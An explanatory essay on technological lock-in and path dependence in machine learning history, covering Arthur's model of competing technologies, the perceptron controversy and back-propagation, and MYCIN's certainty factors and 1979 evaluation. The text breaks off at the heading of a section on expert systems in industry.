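# How dominant methods crowded out alternatives in machine learning, and what that suggests about AI safety research

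## Lock-in: what it means and how it comes about

Machine learning builds programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since the 1950s, its researchers have several times concentrated on one method while rival methods lost funding, staff and space in journals. Some of those rivals later became dominant. Economists call a similar pattern in technology markets lock-in. This history matters to AI safety research, which looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing harm, because that field may also be concentrating on a few methods.

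The theory of flight provides an early example from outside computing. In 1894 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that a wing gets its lift from air circulating around it. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) recounts that the mathematical physicists at Cambridge dismissed the idea, partly because Lanchester had no elite academic credentials and partly because they insisted on exact solutions. A rival school at Göttingen in Germany allowed approximations and got usable predictions for aircraft from the circulation theory, which the British eventually accepted.

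Lock-in occurs when a method stays dominant because people have built so much around it that no single researcher would gain enough from switching to justify the effort. Nobody switches alone, even though everyone might be better off if they all switched together. The economic historian Paul David, who made the typewriter keyboard the standard example, defines lock-in in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000) as a system's entry into a region, good or bad, that it cannot leave without a shock from outside.

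Path dependence means that the outcome depends on the order of early events, not only on the merits of the options. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. His rivals for the contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Stephenson's gauge is now used on more than half of the world's railway routes, although most engineers have preferred a broader one.

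Increasing returns are the usual reason early events have such lasting effects, meaning that each new user of a method makes it more attractive to the next through tools, training, hardware and shared knowledge. Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use the best dam sites first.

One method crowds out another when it takes people, money or publication space from it. A method that only grows more slowly than its rival has not been crowded out. Suppose a field expands from 100 researchers to 400 while an old method keeps its 50. The method's share drops from a half to an eighth, but it has lost no researchers. If 40 of those 50 left because the grants now went to a rival, the rival would have crowded it out.

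Two ideas from machine learning also recur in this history. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from examples. Suppose a very small model multiplies its input by a single number, currently 2. For an input of 3 it predicts 6, but the right answer is 9, so the squared error is 9. Training nudges the number in the direction that lowers the error, say to 2.18, which raises the prediction to 6.54 and reduces the squared error to about 6.05. A computer repeats such steps over many examples until the error stops falling. Large modern models contain billions of adjustable numbers, and training them takes specialised chips, a great deal of data and much practical knowledge of which settings work. Training can also get stuck where every small change to the numbers raises the error, even though very different numbers would give a much lower one. Mabrok likens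 science as a whole to this, with researchers making the next tractable improvement and settling where no small change helps. He offers an analogy and case studies but doesn't measure how often this happens.

A benchmark is a fixed dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to rank methods. For example, methods might label 10,000 photographs with known contents and be ranked by the percentage they get right. Benchmarks let strangers compare results without having to trust each other, but they also favour mature methods. A method that hundreds of people have tuned for a decade will usually beat one that three people started last year, regardless of which has more potential. A score can also measure progress toward the wrong goal. In 1997 the AI pioneer John McCarthy compared research on computer chess to genetics devoted to breeding racing fruit flies, and *Dead Zone of Accountability*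 (2025) extends this criticism to general-purpose machine learning.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The best-known account of how chance and increasing returns combine comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. He set it out in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Users arrive one at a time, in an order an observer cannot predict. Each takes whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

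The model carries over to research if methods take the place of technologies. Say that half of all researchers value method A at 10 and method B at 8, perhaps because of their background or the problems they work on, and that the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a method adds 1 to its value for everyone who arrives later. With *a* adopters of A and *b* adopters of B so far, the values are:

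| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who favours A | 10 + *a* | 8 + *b* |
| Researcher who favours B | 8 + *a* | 10 + *b* |

A researcher who favours B gives it up when 8 + *a* is greater than 10 + *b*, which means when A leads by more than 2 adopters. The same holds in reverse for a researcher who favours A. Once either method leads by more than 2, then, everyone chooses it, and every choice lengthens the lead. One possible run goes like this:

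| Arrival | Favours | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 4 |
| 7 | B | 13 | 11 | A | 5 |

Four of these seven researchers favour A and three favour B, yet six of them end up with A. If the same seven arrive in a different order, with the three who favour B first, B leads by 3 before anyone else chooses. The next researcher favours A, but B is now worth 11 to them and A is worth 10, so they choose B. The remaining three do the same, and all seven adopt B.

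Since either kind of researcher is equally likely to arrive next, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If researchers who find the two methods equally attractive follow their own taste, one method locks in once it leads by 3. From an even start, this takes nine arrivals on average. If A leads by *L* adopters, its chance of winning is (*L* + 3)/6, so a single early adopter raises it from 1/2 to 2/3. To lock in, a method's lead must exceed the difference in taste divided by the gain per adopter, here 2 divided by 1. In a version Puffert tabulates, a method gains 1 for every ten adopters, so the lead must exceed 20, which takes about 440 arrivals on average. Weaker increasing returns delay lock-in but don't prevent it, as long as each new adopter keeps adding to a method's value.

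Chance here means what Arthur calls small events, which are anything the observer's model leaves out, such as who happened to arrive first and why. He also identifies two exceptions to lock-in. If the gains from extra adopters run out early enough, both technologies can survive. If returns diminish, the leader becomes less attractive as it spreads, and in his symmetrical case each technology's share settles at half.

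So far, the winner has been no worse than the loser. Suppose instead that each adopter of B adds 2 to its value, while each adopter of A still adds 1. One time in eight, the first three arrivals all favour A. A is then worth 11 to the next researcher who favours B, and B is worth 10, so that researcher chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards. After 20 adopters, A is worth 30 to those who favour it and 28 to those who favour B. If all 20 had chosen B, it would be worth 48 to those who favour A and 50 to those who favour B.

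Arthur made the same point with a table in which everyone has the same tastes. When the table is rescaled to single adopters, the payoff from A starts at 10 and rises by 1 with each adoption, while the payoff from B starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first researcher compares 10 with 4 and chooses A, the second compares 11 with 4 and does the same, and nobody ever adopts B. Ten adopters of A receive a total of 145, whereas ten adopters of B would have received 175. In this version, A wins whatever order the researchers arrive in, because each considers only their own payoff and the first few would lose by choosing B.

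The article had trouble getting accepted. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, says it challenged economic orthodoxy so much that it went through 14 rewrites. It has been cited more than 13,000 times, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

### Where increasing returns come from in research

Arthur's model takes the gain per adopter as given. In research, part of that gain comes from tools. A newcomer to a popular method finds working code, known settings and colleagues who have already met the same errors, while a newcomer to an unpopular one has to write and debug everything. Hardware adds to this, since chips perform some calculations far faster than others. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. Existing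 equipment also limits what can be adopted next. Puffert points out that railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so each new piece has to fit the old ones, and the gauge lasts longer than any piece of equipment that uses it. Similarly, a new method has to fit a laboratory's existing chips, software and stored data.

A technology can also win because people are trained to use it. In David's account of the QWERTY keyboard, typing schools and manuals first taught eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY machines. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists who knew them, and typists learned QWERTY because they expected to find it in offices. Mabrok sees a similar effect in doctoral training, where a scientist who has spent years mastering one set of techniques has good reason to stay with it even if a better one exists.

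Scientists trained on the dominant method go on to judge each other's work. They know how to recognise a sound paper that uses it, and Mabrok argues that a radical alternative therefore faces a much higher bar. Funding agencies ask for preliminary results, which researchers working on a neglected method often cannot supply. *Dead Zone of Accountability* cites the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli on the negative reviews and refused grants that researchers can face when they try to change an accepted way of working. Benchmarks reinforce the preference for the dominant method once reviewers expect papers to report scores on them. These claims are plausible and the mechanisms are familiar, but the evidence is mostly argument and example. The same is true of a newer worry in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), that AI research agents will favour well-known methods and highly cited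 papers because their training data is skewed towards them.

Unlike the other sources, tools and know-how such as software can be copied without depriving anyone of them. A grant, a doctoral student or a conference slot that goes to A cannot also go to B, so competition for these can crowd B out as well as make A more attractive.

### The objection of Liebowitz and Margolis

A method that stays dominant for decades may be the best one available. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) made this argument against the existing literature on lock-in. Its main example was the contest between two home video formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, which many writers had described as the victory of an inferior product. Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for about two years. VHS arrived there in 1977 with a larger cassette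 and a longer recording time, and outsold Betamax within months. Reviewers found no consistent difference in picture quality. On this reading, buyers got the format they preferred, despite Betamax's early lead.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which Arthur's table helps to explain:

- *First-degree* path dependence does no harm. Early choices had lasting effects, but no better path was available, as when two methods are equally good and the field happens to settle on A.
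- *Second-degree* path dependence leads to regret. B turns out to have been better, but when researchers chose A nobody knew how fast B would improve.
- *Third-degree* path dependence is a failure. Somebody knew, or could have found out, that B was better, and a feasible way of getting there would have been worth its full cost, yet the field went to A.

Only the last, in their view, conflicts with standard economics, and they knew of no convincing case of it in a market. They argue that a known improvement gives somebody a motive to bring it about. In Arthur's table, the first researcher would lose 6 by taking B instead of A, and the second, with one adopter of B already in place, would lose 3. The third would do equally well with either. A sponsor who paid slightly more than 9 in total could therefore move the whole field to B, and ten adopters would gain 30 between them. A patent owner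 can recover such an outlay later through the price. Research methods often have no such owner, so the argument is weaker for science than for markets, although a funding agency or a large company can sometimes act as the sponsor.

Defenders of path dependence replied in two ways. Puffert describes the small coal wagons that British railways kept into the middle of the twentieth century. One historian estimates that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent and earned a social return of about 24 percent. But private owners, including collieries, held many of the wagons, regulation required the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and most of the savings would come only after a large share of the old wagons had gone. The small wagons disappeared soon after the state took over the railways and the coal industry. Whether this case counts as third-degree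 depends on what it would have cost to change the rules sooner, which nobody has worked out. David objects to the test itself. If the expense of escaping a bad position proves that people are right to stay there, the test ignores the possibility that a different early choice would have spared them the expense.

Liebowitz and Margolis raise a harder problem for the history of science in a footnote, where they grant that a technology's superiority has no meaning apart from the state of knowledge, which depends on which technologies people have tried. In another note, they conclude that nobody can ever prove or refute the claim that electric cars might have beaten petrol ones after a century of equal investment. The same problem arises in research. If nobody works on a method, nobody learns how fast it would have improved, so a neglected method looks much like a bad one. Historians have more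 evidence when a few people kept working on the losing method. Those people's results show what contemporaries could have known, and the date of the method's comeback may show whether it had lacked supporters or fast enough computers.

### Five questions for each case

Philosophers of science have built formal models of how a research community divides its effort between methods. For historical cases, five plainer questions are enough to separate lock-in from deserved success:

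1. What dominated, and by what measure: papers, money, jobs or products in use?
2. What did the field set aside, and did the leader crowd it out or merely grow faster?
3. What held the leader in place? The answer may be that it worked better than anything else at the time.
4. What dislodged it, if anything did? On David's definition this should be a shock from outside, such as new hardware, new data or a change in who pays.
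5. What did the delay cost, and how much of that cost could people have foreseen and avoided with what they knew then?

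## Neural networks and symbolic AI, 1958 to 1986

In the late 1950s, American researchers were trying to build intelligent machines in two main ways. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, then manipulates them to reason. A neural network consists of layers of simple units and learns the weights of the connections between them from data. By the late 1960s symbolic AI dominated, and few researchers still worked on neural networks, which became popular again only after 1986. Many short histories attribute the decline to one book, *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, checked that account against documents and interviews with many of those involved, and found that two of the three main American neural network groups had left the field before the book came out.

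### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted to explain how a brain could learn to recognise things. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) proposed a network that stores what it has learned in its connections instead of keeping copies of images. The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for the work. His team's first machine, the Mark 1, filled a room and had a grid of 20 by 20 light sensors, 512 "association units" and 8 response units. Fixed, random wiring linked the sensors to the association units. Only the connections from the association units to the response units could change, and electric motors turned the dials that set their weights.

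A response unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The learning rule that Rosenblatt published in 1960 changes the weights only after a wrong output. It adds a fixed amount to the weight of every active connection if the unit output 0 instead of 1, and subtracts that amount if the unit output 1 instead of 0.

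Suppose a unit with two inputs should output 1 whenever at least one of them is on. Its threshold is 1, both weights start at 0 and each correction is 0.5:

| Inputs | Right answer | Weighted sum | Output | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1 |

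After these four corrections, the unit gets every case right, including the one where both inputs are off and the output should be 0. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights solves a task, his rule will find a solution after a finite number of corrections, as long as every example keeps coming up. In the same year, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford published a similar rule, in which the correction is proportional to the difference between the weighted sum and the right answer.

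After a Navy press conference in July 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer only judged whether a square was on the left or the right of an image, and got 97 out of 100 right. It grouped images by how much they overlapped on the sensor grid, so it could not recognise a familiar shape in a new position. Rosenblatt also made some bold claims, but in his 1958 paper he wrote that the perceptron reached its limit at relations between things, such as naming the object to the left of a square. He thought that this would need a system "more advanced in principle".

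### The exclusive-or proof

Rosenblatt's guarantee covers only tasks that some set of weights can solve. The simplest task outside it is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that a single unit with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t* could compute it. Four conditions would have to hold:

1. Both inputs off, output 0: 0 < *t*
2. Only the first on, output 1: *w*₁ ≥ *t*
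3. Only the second on, output 1: *w*₂ ≥ *t*
4. Both on, output 0: *w*₁ + *w*₂ < *t*

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2*t*. Since *t* is positive, 2*t* is greater than *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t*. This contradicts condition 4, so no such weights exist.

One extra unit solves the problem. It has a threshold of 1.5 and receives each input with a weight of 1, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input with a weight of 1 and the extra unit with a weight of −2. When both inputs are on, the output unit's sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and it stays off. Researchers call such an intermediate unit a hidden unit, and a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights a multilayer network.

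Researchers already knew all of this in 1969. J. K. Hawkins had discussed the exclusive-or problem and the multilayer solution in a 1961 review. A person could choose the weights for a small case by hand, as above, but nobody had a reliable rule for a multilayer network to learn them.

### What Minsky and Papert proved and what they guessed

Rosenblatt's machine had more than a single unit, and an association unit connected to both inputs could serve as the hidden unit above. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many sensors an association unit would have to connect to. They called the largest number of sensors connected to any one association unit in a perceptron its order. They considered a perceptron interesting only if its order stayed small as the image grew, because it would then combine many simple, local observations.

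They proved that two tasks fail this test. The first is parity, deciding whether the number of lit points is odd or even. Exclusive-or is parity with two points. Parity requires at least one association unit to connect to every point in the image. On the Mark 1's grid that means 400 connections, but its association units had at most 40. The second task is connectedness, deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. The order it requires grows without limit as the image gets larger.

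Minsky and Papert also considered perceptrons whose association units each connect only to points inside a small circle. Their proof that these perceptrons cannot detect connectedness is much like the one for exclusive-or. It uses a figure in two pieces, too long for any circle to reach both ends. A change at the left end joins the pieces, and so does a change at the right end, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. Because no circle reaches both ends, the changes add the same amounts, *a* and *b*, to the original weighted sum *S* whether they are made separately or together. To classify the first three figures correctly, the perceptron needs *S* < *t*, *S* + *a* ≥ *t* and *S* + *b* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold. Then *a* must be positive, so *S* + *a* + *b* > *t*, and the perceptron wrongly reports that the figure with both changes is in one piece.

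Minsky and Papert emphasized that an ordinary computer program solves both tasks easily by working through the image point by point. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a 1970 review that people can't do these tasks at a glance either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or an even number of dots. His reply is a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but a weaker defence of it as a useful machine.

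Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about multilayer networks. They reported "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem. They allowed that someone might still find a powerful learning theorem for these networks. Block objected that they had treated the simple perceptron as the final structure, when its supporters regarded it as a first step.

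### Why the three groups stopped

Minsky and Rosenblatt had gone to school together in New York, and they argued about perceptrons in public at conferences from the late 1950s. Minsky published his main objections in 1961. Papert joined him at MIT in 1963, and the two spent several years turning their intuitions into proofs. The neural network researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these arguments had already affected the field by the mid-1960s. Rosenblatt himself recognized that perceptrons had limitations, and in a 1962 book he listed fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier layers and how to separate a figure from its background.

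Widrow's group at Stanford worked on multilayer networks, but he told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile, the learning rule he had developed with Hoff was proving useful in antennas that could tune out a jamming signal, and in about 1965 he moved to that work. When *Perceptrons* appeared, he thought its theorems were largely irrelevant because his group had already been studying more complicated networks.

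The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had built a neural network machine called Minos. Its researchers could not train more than one layer, and their funding ran out in 1966. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. They then started work on a mobile robot called Shakey, funded by the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Charles Rosen, who led the effort to get the funding, recalled that it took up to two years, partly because some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

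Rosenblatt kept working on a perceptron called Tobermory, which was meant to see, hear and speak, until he died in a sailing accident in 1971. He lacked money, though recollections of how much he had differ widely. Marvin Denicoff of ONR remembered that his office could offer about $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The two figures may not cover the same projects, since Rosenblatt also studied memory in rats. O'Brien blamed the loss of funding on the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have direct military relevance. But that amendment applied to the 1970 budget, and Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared.

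Symbolic AI was well funded. ARPA supplied about 75 percent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, according to an estimate that Olazaran takes from the historian James Fleck, and concentrated it on a few centres, chiefly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. The money also bought computers, which were scarce. SRI's neural network group had no computer of its own for simulations until 1964. The editors left neural networks out of the leading AI anthology of 1963 on the grounds that progress there was "barely discernible".

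Symbolic AI partly crowded out neural networks. SRI is the clearest case, since its staff moved from neural networks to symbolic AI and ARPA paid them for the new work. Widrow left for engineering, where his methods worked better. His group and SRI had also run into the same technical obstacle, which more money might not have removed.

### Papert's account

Competition for funding was one of the motives for writing *Perceptrons*. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and to annoyance that money and effort were going into what he considered misleading applications of neural networks. He retold the affair as the story of Snow White. Two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, live happily until "Lord DARPA" (DARPA is ARPA's later name) arrives with his fortune. The artificial sister sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival and bring back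 the heart as proof, but they bring back a pig's heart. The pig's heart stands for what they had actually shown, the limits of one simple class of network, which readers took as proof that the whole approach had failed.

Papert blamed the misreading on a habit in AI of looking for one mechanism that explains everything, and pointed out that more than half the book describes what perceptrons can do. Minsky had given a different impression in 1981, telling an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book had "put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too thorough, leaving no easy problems for students. By 1988 neural networks were fashionable again, and Papert had more reason to play down the book's hostility.

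In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the official interpretation, that the field had to abandon neural networks, resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. His approach calls for some caution because it starts from the view that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, which makes him likely to find social causes. His own interviews show that failure to train multilayer networks mattered greatly to Widrow and SRI. *Perceptrons* probably discouraged people from entering the field more than it drove out those already there.

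### What continued elsewhere

The Widrow-Hoff rule later succeeded in telecommunications. From 1965, R. W. Lucky's team at Bell Laboratories developed adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to the distortion on a particular telephone line. According to Widrow, the filters let a line carry four times as much data. Other engineers used the rule to cancel echoes on long-distance and satellite calls. Widrow described the filter in a modem as a neural network with a single neuron.

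Pattern recognition also separated from AI. In 1973 the organisers of the main international AI conference decided not to accept papers on it. A few scattered researchers kept working on neural networks without a large funder. One was Stephen Grossberg in the United States, who recalled indifference and hostility from Minsky and Papert while he was a professor at MIT. In Japan, Shun'ichi Amari studied the mathematics of learning in networks, and Kunihiko Fukushima built a multilayer network for recognising characters. In Finland, Teuvo Kohonen worked on associative memory and on networks that organise themselves without being given the right answers.

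### The discoveries of back-propagation

Training a multilayer network is difficult because the examples specify what the output units should do but not what the hidden units should do. Back-propagation solves this by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. Rosenblatt used the term in 1962 for a procedure that passed corrections backwards, but he had no mathematical theory of how well it would work.

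One obstacle was the threshold. If a unit jumps from 0 to 1, a small change to a weight usually leaves its output exactly as it was, so there is no way to tell whether the change was a step in the right direction. The later method replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, *o* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the weighted sum minus the threshold. The slope of this curve is *o*(1 − *o*). Training on one example then takes four steps:

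1. Feed in the example and calculate the output of every unit.
2. For each output unit, multiply the difference between the right answer and the actual output by the slope. This is the unit's error signal.
3. For each hidden unit, multiply the error signal of every output unit it feeds by the weight of the connection. Add up the results and multiply the total by the hidden unit's own slope.
4. Change each weight by the learning rate times the error signal of the unit it leads to times the signal it carried.

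Suppose a hidden unit gives 0.5 and feeds an output unit through a weight of 4. The output unit also gives 0.5, but should give 1. Its error signal is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The hidden unit's error signal is 0.125 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.125. With a learning rate of 1, the weight between the two units rises by 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625, and the weight from an input of 1 to the hidden unit rises by 0.125. Each weight moves in the direction that reduces the error. Calculating all the error signals takes about as much computation as running the network forwards.

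Several people arrived at backpropagation separately. Engineers working on control theory used similar calculations in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1970 the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa described a general way of calculating derivatives by working backwards through a computation, but he did not apply it to neural networks.

Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, did have neural networks in mind. He told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky found it unpromising. Minsky also remembered Werbos, and called the idea trivial, saying that it learned slowly and was liable to get stuck. Werbos's thesis committee judged a paper on multilayer perceptrons too slight for a doctorate, so his 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting instead. In 1981 he proposed a neural network project to Charles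 Smith, a mathematician at MIT, and was turned down. Most of this story rests on Werbos's memory, but Minsky's recollection supports his account of their exchange.

David Parker in the United States and Yann Le Cun in France published similar methods in 1985. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version that caught on. Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos until after it was published. The three presented their results as an answer to Minsky and Papert, and showed small networks learning exclusive-or and parity. By one count, the number of neural network researchers rose from about 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988.

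Minsky and Papert repeated their criticism in 1988. They pointed out that a network had needed 45,200 presentations to learn parity for only four inputs, and that nobody had a theory of which problems the method could handle. This time the criticism had little effect. Backpropagation alone cannot explain the change, since Werbos had proposed much the same algorithm years before. Papert attributed the revival to a cultural turn towards biology and holistic thinking. A simpler explanation is that in 1986 an established group had working demonstrations that others could repeat on cheap computers.

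### Were the computers too slow?

If no computer of the 1970s could have trained a useful multilayer network, the critics may have set the field back very little. Minsky took roughly this view. He told Olazaran that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for back-propagation, and that in the 1960s an efficient method meant one that needed a few thousand trials. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's funding at ONR, thought building him a larger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

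Computer speed, however, was not an obstacle to the first demonstrations. Papert wrote that the experiments of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease", and a rough calculation supports this. The four-input parity network had 25 adjustable numbers, counting thresholds, and was trained with 45,200 presentations. At perhaps 200 arithmetic operations each, these come to about 9 million operations. A machine that performs 100,000 operations a second would take a minute and a half, and large computers of 1970 were faster than that.

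More impressive results needed much more computing power. NETtalk, a 1986 network that learned to pronounce English text, had about 18,000 connections and trained for roughly 12 hours on a VAX, a common laboratory computer of the 1980s. It reached 95 percent accuracy on the words it had practised and 78 percent on a new passage. The fastest machines of 1970 could have matched a VAX, but they cost millions of dollars and many users had to share them. None of these computers could have trained the deep networks that succeeded after 2012.

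The delay therefore looks different before and after Werbos. In 1969 nobody had shown how to train a multilayer network, so giving up on the idea was at worst what Liebowitz and Margolis would call second-degree path dependence, a choice that people regret only once they know more. From the early 1970s somebody knew how, and testing the method would have taken little more than a student's time and a few hours on a computer. The delay from then on is closer to third-degree path dependence, a failure that people could have avoided, although the immediate gain would have been only a working method for small problems.

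It is impossible to say how much further a larger field would have got by 1986. Widrow wrote in 1990 that back-propagation looked simple in retrospect, and that neural network researchers in the 1960s never thought of it largely because they nearly always used units with a sharp threshold. Replacing that threshold with a smooth curve required no new hardware. If more people had been working on the problem in the 1970s, someone might have tried it sooner and got other researchers to pay attention.

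## Expert systems, 1965 to 1993

While research on perceptrons was dwindling, symbolic AI researchers at Stanford were developing the expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow problem. In 1965 they began work on the first, DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer readings. Companies and governments began spending heavily on expert systems in the early 1980s, but the market had collapsed by the end of the decade. During the same period, most AI researchers rejected probability theory as impractical and then returned to it.

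### How MYCIN worked

MYCIN, which doctors and computer scientists at Stanford began in 1972, recommended antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Doctors often have to treat these illnesses before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work with uncertain evidence. It eventually had about 500 rules. Van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints rule 36, which has three conditions:

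1. The organism is Gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a standard laboratory dye.
2. It is shaped like a rod.
3. It grows without oxygen.

If all three hold, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. A factor of 1 makes the conclusion certain, −1 rules it out, and 0 leaves belief unchanged.

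MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked the conditions of each. If it lacked a fact, it looked for rules that could establish that fact, and it asked the doctor only if those rules failed. If the doctor didn't know, it skipped the rule. A doctor could type WHY at any question to see the rule that had prompted it.

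When the conditions themselves were uncertain, MYCIN took the least certain one and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. If the laboratory was sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure that the organism grew without oxygen, rule 36 contributed 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Two rules that supported the same conclusion with factors *X* and *Y* gave a combined factor of

*X* + *Y*(1 − *X*).

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore gave 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule removed half the doubt the first had left, and applying them in the other order gave the same result.

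Evidence against a conclusion caused more trouble, because MYCIN at first subtracted the total against from the total in favour. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the program's developers, describes a case in which eight or nine supporting rules add up to 0.999 and one opposing rule has a factor of 0.8. The difference is 0.199, and MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one rule could cancel all the others. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller total, which gives more than 0.99 in the same case.

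### The blinded evaluation of 1979

In an early test of MYCIN on blood infections, the judges knew which advice came from the program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) removed this source of bias. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The tenth prescription for each case was the one the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions in random order, without knowing that a computer had produced any of them.

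| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
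| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5 percent. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, and the reported significance test shows only that the ten prescribers did not all perform equally well. The result supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists at this task, but not that it was better. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case four prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable organism either, but they often gave two or three antibiotics, and in six cases one or none would have been enough.

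### Why hospitals never used it

Despite these scores, no hospital used MYCIN in routine care. Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the open questions, but *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* mostly gives more practical reasons. Most physicians were happy with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a session could take 30 minutes to an hour.

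The MYCIN team also had its own reasons to stop. Two of its infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, funding to add more medical knowledge was hard to get, and the computer scientists wanted to fix the design's faults in a new system. Active research on MYCIN ended in late 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

ONCOCIN, the successor to MYCIN, advised on cancer chemotherapy, and doctors at Stanford's oncology clinic began using it in May 1981. It replaced a paper form they had to fill in anyway, and a session took 5 to 7 minutes. This suggests that convenience affected whether doctors used such systems more than any general distrust of advice from a computer did.

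### From Stanford to industry

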